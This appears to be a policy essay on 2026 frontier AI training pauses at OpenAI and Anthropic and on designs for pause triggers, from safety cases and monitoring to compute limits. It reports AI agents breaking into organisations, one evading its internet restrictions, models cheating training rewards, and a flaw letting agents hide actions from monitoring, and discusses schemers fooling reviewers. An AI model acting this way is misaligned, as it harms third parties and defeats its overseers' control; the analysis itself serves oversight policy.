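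Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI was responding to what the model could do, before it had caused a comparable incident. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the delay may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. The delay is also the year's best evidence that a capability trigger can make a developer act. By 1 September, less than four weeks later, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was at the critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

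OpenAI said it had paused only some of its research and training, and none of the products that customers used. It wrote that the restrictions had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure, and its new monitoring continued to use computing power after the training resumed. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs a few days later.

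Sam Altman gave a broader reason for OpenAI's slowdown than the Hugging Face breach. He told TIME that OpenAI's most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while advancing faster than expected, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. He also wrote that the whole field would need shared safety standards but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime, according to the forum discussion *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*.

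Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not follow at first. It said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the disagreement could put the two companies on different release schedules just as both prepared to sell shares. Meta appeared to be speeding up, judging by the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

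Anthropic also had incidents of its own. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, which it discovered by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. At the end of August it announced that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks for reward. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies blamed such environments for part of the problem, because a model can learn to earn reward in them by cheating or taking harmful actions. A partial pause is consistent with Anthropic's statement that its models did not need a general one, but the two companies' conduct differed less than the August headlines suggested.

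### The September halt and the shelved release

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's explanation that its safety case for the run relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitoring to detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

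OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its defences further. It also abandoned the model from that run for good, although the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. This is a clear example of a developer giving up work it had already paid for, though outsiders do not know how much OpenAI had spent on the model.

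OpenAI ended the halt on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use. It had first set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (ANI) gives the company's count of 11 days, which starts from the incident. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to halt development to 25 September, so the wider pause may have lasted only six days.

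Outsiders learned of the restart three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

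OpenAI told Condon that it expects to have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge. It was under no legal pressure to pause. Donald Trump had just told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 that month.

OpenAI also halted the rollout of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports, in an entry dated 28 September, that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Of the year's cases, this is the closest to a pause over a failed alignment test. It could also be the most expensive kind of pause for a given length, since the company has already paid to build the model and earns nothing from it. However, OpenAI still had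 GPT-6 Astra to sell, which would have reduced the loss.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

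Anthropic moved the start of its next AI model from November to January, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These figures suggest that Anthropic is using the delay for substantial work, although they come from Amodei himself.

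He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up almost half the lead. The immediate loss in sales is much smaller. If the whole delay carries through to the model's release, the formula used earlier gives $0.2 billion to $0.6 billion in lost revenue at third-quarter growth rates. Anthropic has not published its own estimate. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially, but the company kept updating Mythos and Fable during these months, so customers still received improvements.

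Anthropic slowed down even though OpenAI, its main competitor, had resumed training on 1 October. Anthropic's February policy commits it to pause only when it has a significant lead, so the delay seems to go further than the policy required. This counts against the strongest version of the commercial objection, that no developer will voluntarily fall behind.

Anthropic will also try a shorter delay. After training any model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Like a prerequisite-based pause, this delay depends on a model's capability, not on misbehaviour. But it restricts only one internal use, and its length is fixed in advance.

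Amodei does not regard any of this as a step towards stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that developers could build AI safely.

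### No pause at the prerequisites

None of these pauses began simply because a model showed situational awareness or long-horizon planning. OpenAI suspended its long-horizon model only after the model had broken rules. The company also released GPT-6 Astra even though the model's reasoning often included references to being tested.

The halt over Astra's cyber capability shows that a developer can keep a commitment to pause based only on what a model is able to do. Safeguards were enough to end that halt, so OpenAI could sell Astra with the capability intact. They would not be enough to end a pause over the prerequisites of scheming. The other halts could end on terms similar to Astra's. Engineers could close a gap in a network or move work to a safer environment, and the company itself decided when they had done enough.

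The halts with a known length were also short. Doubling the length of a pause more than doubles the lost revenue, so a developer that pauses for two or six weeks might not pause for a year. Anthropic's delay could become a better test if the work is unfinished in January. Even then, the company would be extending a delay it had chosen and working through a list of tasks, whereas a developer that paused until it could rule out hidden goals would have no such list.

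The public record may also omit cases where a developer saw a warning and carried on. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies during a security test in May, and did so only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. If outsiders can take four months to learn of a break-in, they could easily miss a test result that should have triggered a pause but did not.

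### Publicity and share sales

Some observers suspect that the companies had other motives for slowing down. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September and Altman and Musk agreed, Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asked whether this was a safety pause or a "strategic retreat". The article contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference, where researchers helped to keep new DNA technologies from getting ahead of what was known about their safety, with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. It predicts that AI companies will behave more like Boeing, because they are commercial rivals seeking to dominate a market before selling shares. Someone in the forum discussion of OpenAI's August pause also raised the company's finances.

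The timing of Anthropic's delay gives this suspicion only limited support. The company raised $81 billion when it listed on 19 November and announced the delay 11 days later, so the announcement could not have raised the price in that sale, though a general reputation for caution might have. OpenAI's pauses came with admissions that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, which is bad publicity for a product that customers must trust with their own systems. OpenAI also abandoned a training run, though a company interested only in appearances could have done something less expensive.

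Amodei would not accept that a precaution is insincere because it improves a company's reputation. He argues that responsible practices spread because they attract staff and customers, which pushes competitors to copy them. Anthropic asks recruits who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. If he is right, publicity can offset some of the revenue a developer loses by pausing. But most of the credit comes when the pause is announced, while the lost revenue grows every month, so publicity is more likely to make up for a six-week pause than a year-long one.

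## Triggers that would cost less or bind more

Because a pause at the prerequisites of scheming has no clear end, several proposals change what the trigger requires or how many developers it binds. A good design has to take effect before a hidden failure, cost developers little enough that they keep complying, and be hard to evade. These aims conflict because the cheapest designs let a developer continue most of its work, and a scheming model could still do harm there.

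### Stopping only without an accepted safety case

A combined trigger would pause a model's development only if the model had the prerequisites for deception and its developer could not produce a safety case that an outside reviewer accepted. It would act as early as a pause triggered by the prerequisites alone, but it would stop fewer harmless models.

How many fewer models the trigger stops depends on the reviewer. In the earlier invented example, 850 of 1,000 models had the prerequisites, and 50 of those were schemers. Suppose the reviewer accepts safety cases for 80 percent of the harmless models and 20 percent of the schemers. The trigger then stops 200 models, and 20 percent of them are schemers, compared with 6 percent of the original 850. But if the reviewer can't distinguish schemers from harmless models and accepts 80 percent of each, the trigger stops 170 models, of which only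 10 are schemers, and the reviewer approves the other 40 schemers.

If a model has the prerequisites for deception, its safety case would have to show that monitoring and security would prevent serious harm even if the model schemed. This may become harder to show if new models, like Astra, are harder to monitor.

The review itself need not take long. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took its six reviewers about 78 working days combined, so they could have finished in under three weeks working full time. A developer could still evade the rule by choosing a lenient reviewer.

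In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, suggests a way to make that harder. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk that each company's work will pose over a coming period. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and set a maximum allowed risk. A company with a strong safety case could continue at full speed, while others could lower their risk by using safer methods, such as not training a model against what a monitor sees in the model's reasoning.

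The group's example of a limit is a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, which it admits is enormous compared with the limits for aircraft. With three companies at that limit, the combined risk would reach about 42 percent after 18 months and 60 percent after 30, so a rule that lengthened the transition to very powerful AI would also have to lower the monthly limit. The risk estimates would also depend on judgement. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

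### More supervision instead of a stop

A graduated trigger would require more evidence or closer supervision as the prerequisites of deception grew, and a pause only at the highest level. Google DeepMind's current rule on stealth and situational awareness is a modest version of this. A stricter version might require monitoring whole sessions once a model could work alone for eight hours.

Monitoring would cost much less than stopping. OpenAI estimates that it adds 20 percent to the cost of running a model, so a developer that spent $1 billion a month running its models would spend an extra $1.2 billion over six months. That is less than a quarter of the lowest estimate given earlier for the revenue Anthropic would lose in a six-month pause.

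The supervision would start before any misbehaviour, but it would prevent harm only if the monitor detected what the model was doing. A developer could also weaken the rule by adjusting the monitor to interrupt less often. Outsiders could guard against this by planting simulated attacks and counting how many the monitor caught. The developer could promise to stop if more than, say, 1 in 100 got through, and to resume once it had fixed the monitor.

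That would give the pause a condition for ending that engineers could meet. But the count would be only as good as the planted attacks, and a scheming model might find an attack that nobody had thought to plant.

### Waiting before a new model helps to build the next

Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts only the use of a new model for research on future models. Safety work is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news coverage. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him comparing the wait to a "control rod" that keeps AI from accelerating its own development out of control.

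How much research time a wait would lose depends on what the engineers use in the meantime. Suppose a new model speeds up research by a factor of 1.9, METR's central estimate for Anthropic, and the previous model by 1.5, an invented figure. The table shows the loss for each wait.

| Wait | Time lost using the previous model | Time lost using no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 13 days | 28 days |
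| 90 days | 19 days | 43 days |

These losses recur with every model the rule covers. If a developer finished a new model every two months, a 90-day wait would always keep its researchers at least one model behind. But the developer could sell the new model during the wait, so the effect on revenue would be indirect.

A wait would begin before any misbehaviour and would delay one of the worst things a scheming model could do, sabotaging its successor. Whether it prevented the sabotage would depend on what testers learned in the meantime. Apollo had three days with Astra and could not draw a conclusion about its alignment. A 90-day wait would give testers 30 times as long, but more tests reveal little about a model that recognises every one as a test. The extra time would be more useful for studying the model's internal activity or its behaviour with real customers.

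The AI Futures Project proposes a longer version, in which companies could automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually have access to a model before companies used it to build others. The rule would burden companies more when progress is fast, because a nine-month-old model would then be far worse than a new one. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly could accept the rule, because they would expect the older models to be nearly as good as new ones.

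A developer could evade a waiting period by improving its models in steps too small to count as an advance, or by describing capability research as safety work. It could also have the new model produce data for some other stated purpose, then train on that data later. The AI Futures Project would have auditors decide whether what each model was doing counted as AI research. It would like to exempt safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemption if companies exploited it.

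### Selling more and training less

Most pauses require a developer to give up sales, but another of the AI Futures Project's options would require it to use most of its computing power to serve customers. A company might have to devote at least 70 percent to running models for outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, which would leave 5 percent for improving capabilities. The group assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities, by as much as devoting another 5 percent of computing power to them would.

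Under the proposal, the developer would earn money by running existing models on computers that a halt in training might leave idle, as long as customers wanted to use those models more. It would still lose the growth that depends on new models, but so would its American rivals.

Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because many projects are both. The group would therefore make companies publish the results of the safety share and nearly all of its code. A company that did capability research there would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Too much openness could make the safety work less relevant, since companies would not want to use their best models and methods in experiments they had to publish. For this reason, the group would begin with a minimum of about 5 percent and raise it once the rules worked.

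A developer could also get around the sales requirement by having an outside firm generate training data and then buying it back. The group would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and would rely on auditors and whistleblowers to detect breaches.

The rule's more basic weakness as a safeguard against scheming is that it would slow development without examining any particular model, so an existing schemer could continue to work for customers. The group is confident only that strict limits should begin when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. A model could have the prerequisites of scheming well before then. The group also concedes that fixed shares of computing power would add most of the extra time at fairly low capability levels, although time is more useful later, when the risks are higher and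 AI can help more with safety research.

### Pausing together

Sharing the cost among developers is the aim of Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023). The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or deploying similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the result and stop work on similar models too.
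4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, works out why it failed and puts safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, or each sign a contract with the same auditor. In the fourth version, a law requires both the tests and the pause.

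Developers have much less to lose by reporting a dangerous result if they all have to pause together. A developer whose pledge binds only itself falls behind its rivals when it pauses, whereas in a coordinated pause it loses revenue but keeps its position. A developer could still avoid the procedure by not running the tests, or by running them badly. Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers and giving an outside body the right to inspect documents and interview staff.

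They list situational awareness and long-horizon planning among potentially dangerous capabilities, but they want the scheme to apply only to results that are "sufficiently dangerous", and leave it to others to set the level. Every leading model now has the prerequisites of deception to some degree. If these triggered a pause, the scheme's request that developers restrict access to "similar models" already on sale would cover most of the industry's products. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns about $5.7 billion a month, so withdrawing all its models for one month would cost it more than the lower estimate for six months without new ones.

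Alaga and Schuett regard competition law as a particular obstacle. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a joint promise to withhold products could look like such an agreement. Passing results through a shared auditor might avoid some of this problem, though an authority could still treat matching contracts as an agreement between the companies. A legal duty to pause is safer for the companies, because each would be obeying the law rather than a private agreement.

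The companies know that coordinating a slowdown raises legal problems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. According to Inc. Russia, Altman thought the main difficulty was finding a way to slow down without shutting out competitors through regulation or appearing to collude.

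### Thresholds set by an agency

Amodei's November essay favours a law under which government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks of training and internal use as well as release. The authorities could block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

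A legal threshold would cost a developer that complies less than a private promise, because its domestic rivals would face the same limit. The developer could not move the threshold when a product depended on doing so, and the penalty could be large enough to deter a breach. The rule could also cover models used only inside the company. But an agency that wanted the rule to cover scheming would have to say which safeguards are enough for a model whose motives nobody can test, and it would know no more about that than the companies do.

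Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that its rules would bind a company that wanted to evade them. He does not know how to specify a risk report that developers would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate policy "for real". The major developers already test their models, he writes, so a duty to test adds little unless failing has consequences. He considers letting in outside evaluators an excellent commitment, but companies have so far given them less than full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets.

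A law can address some of these weaknesses by setting penalties and giving inspectors a right of access. It is harder to write a rule that a company cannot satisfy on paper while ignoring its purpose, especially in a field where the right test may change within months. Amodei would leave companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they had complied with the new rules. That would give them a reason to do more than the minimum, though a lawsuit could not make up for a catastrophe.

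### A shared limit based on perplexity

Hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The requirements for the first threshold would concern monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing.

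To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests combining other evaluations with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this a week earlier. For each of N tokens, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is then:

L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

A lower value means better prediction. If the logarithms are natural, e^(−L) is the typical probability the model gave to the right token. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the values OpenAI measured on its internal code, and the third column follows from them.

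| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A later OpenAI model, which began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where OpenAI expects further major capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

A limit of this kind could take effect early, because developers can calculate perplexity during pretraining, before they train the model to work as an agent. The model would then have little opportunity to hide its ability by answering at random, as it could under the Berkeley trigger. Pachocki also names a condition for going beyond the limit, such as developing a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning, but researchers would still have to agree on when they had met it.

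The measure is less suited to the prerequisites of scheming. Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and keep training its model to plan and use tools. The limit might also not affect the kind of reasoning about tests that grew during o3's capability training.

Perplexity scores are also hard to compare between companies, because each company uses its own data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised this objection, and that researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out that a low score does not prove accuracy. An independent body could test every model on the same secret set of texts, though scores from models that divide text into tokens differently would need a common unit, such as the average per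 character.

According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the proposal relies on agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role. It doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Nobody can estimate the cost of complying until those details are settled. Altman calls it a "high-level idea" in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

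OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already raised the possibility of something similar, an agreed limit on how fast frontier capabilities could grow each year. OpenAI has now taken one practical step by publishing its perplexity figures, which it acknowledges help its competitors.

### Limits on computing power

The same 2023 proposal suggested an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. A limit on training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, would not depend on testing the model. Inspectors could enforce it before training began, and a model could not avoid it by hiding what it could do.

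The limit on computing power would be costly, because it would stop harmless models along with dangerous ones. An international agreement would at least spread that cost across every developer it covered. The limit would also have to fall over time. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, then after five years a developer could stay within the original limit and train a model that would once have needed 32 times as much. Developers could also evade the limit by splitting one large run into several smaller ones, or by moving work to computers that inspectors did not know about.

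A "hardwired pause" would build the restriction into hardware by allowing only chips that are limited to approved models. Such a chip might refuse any model without a digital signature from the authority. Customers could keep using existing AI, so developers would keep their current sales but lose the growth that depends on new models. The pause would also avoid much of the problem of credible commitment, because a company that changed its mind would lack the hardware to break it.

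It would not help if an approved model was already scheming, since that model could run on every permitted chip. The authority would need a safe way to approve models, which brings back the problem of testing their motives. Governments would also have to find existing chips and replace or modify them. A chip built only to run models can still be useful for training, because much of reinforcement learning consists of running a model and recording what it does. The authority would therefore have to keep developers from moving those records to chips that could train on them.

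The AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown includes modifying data centres so that they can run models but not train them. The group thinks governments should develop the technology now, along with devices that monitor the traffic between computers. Without this preparation, countries might have to switch off most of their AI chips to convince one another that they had stopped. The group also warns that idle computing power would accumulate during an agreement and could make progress extremely fast if the agreement collapsed.

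### Whether a full pause is feasible or desirable

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that this objection applies to a pause by the United States or Anthropic alone. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who mattered. He also says the essay does not explain why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build AI safely, or would notice in time if it could not.

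The United States might be able to pause for a while even without China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead in raw capabilities at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. That would be enough time for a waiting period or a six-month pause, but not for a pause that lasted until someone learned to test an AI's motives. An agreement with China could allow a pause lasting years.

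In September Amodei gave a better argument against pausing too early. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about deception or other agentic behaviour from the weak models of the time. They can learn far more from today's models, he writes, and an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, a pause becomes more useful as well as more expensive once the prerequisites appear.

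Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Under a ban, no developer would have to decide each month whether to continue an open-ended voluntary pause. But the ban would still need a test for when a model was too powerful.

All of the legal designs need a government willing to enforce them. President Trump has cited competition with China to argue for lighter rules, according to InfoCom, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. That may be changing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections and may press for safety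 rules in the new Congress, though the president could resist them. The AI Futures Project thinks state governments or the companies themselves could enforce some of its options.

### Whether the rules would protect the leading companies

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, objects that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut others out. He also complains that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but doesn't address controlling the officials who would have power over it. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) points out that a pause is convenient for a company whose billions of dollars in revenue would continue while its competitors stopped.

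Gupta reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay and his proposals for a law, which suggests that investors did not see the plans as a heavy burden. One day's price change is weak evidence, though, since other news may have caused it and investors may have thought a law unlikely.

Whether a rule protects the leaders depends largely on its design. A ban on any improvement would protect the company with the best model, because no rival could catch up. A fixed ceiling on capability would stop the leader while others could continue until they reached the same level. A waiting period also slows the leader most if it applies only to models that advance the frontier. A threshold that covered only the largest developers would spare startups the cost of compliance until they began to build similar models.
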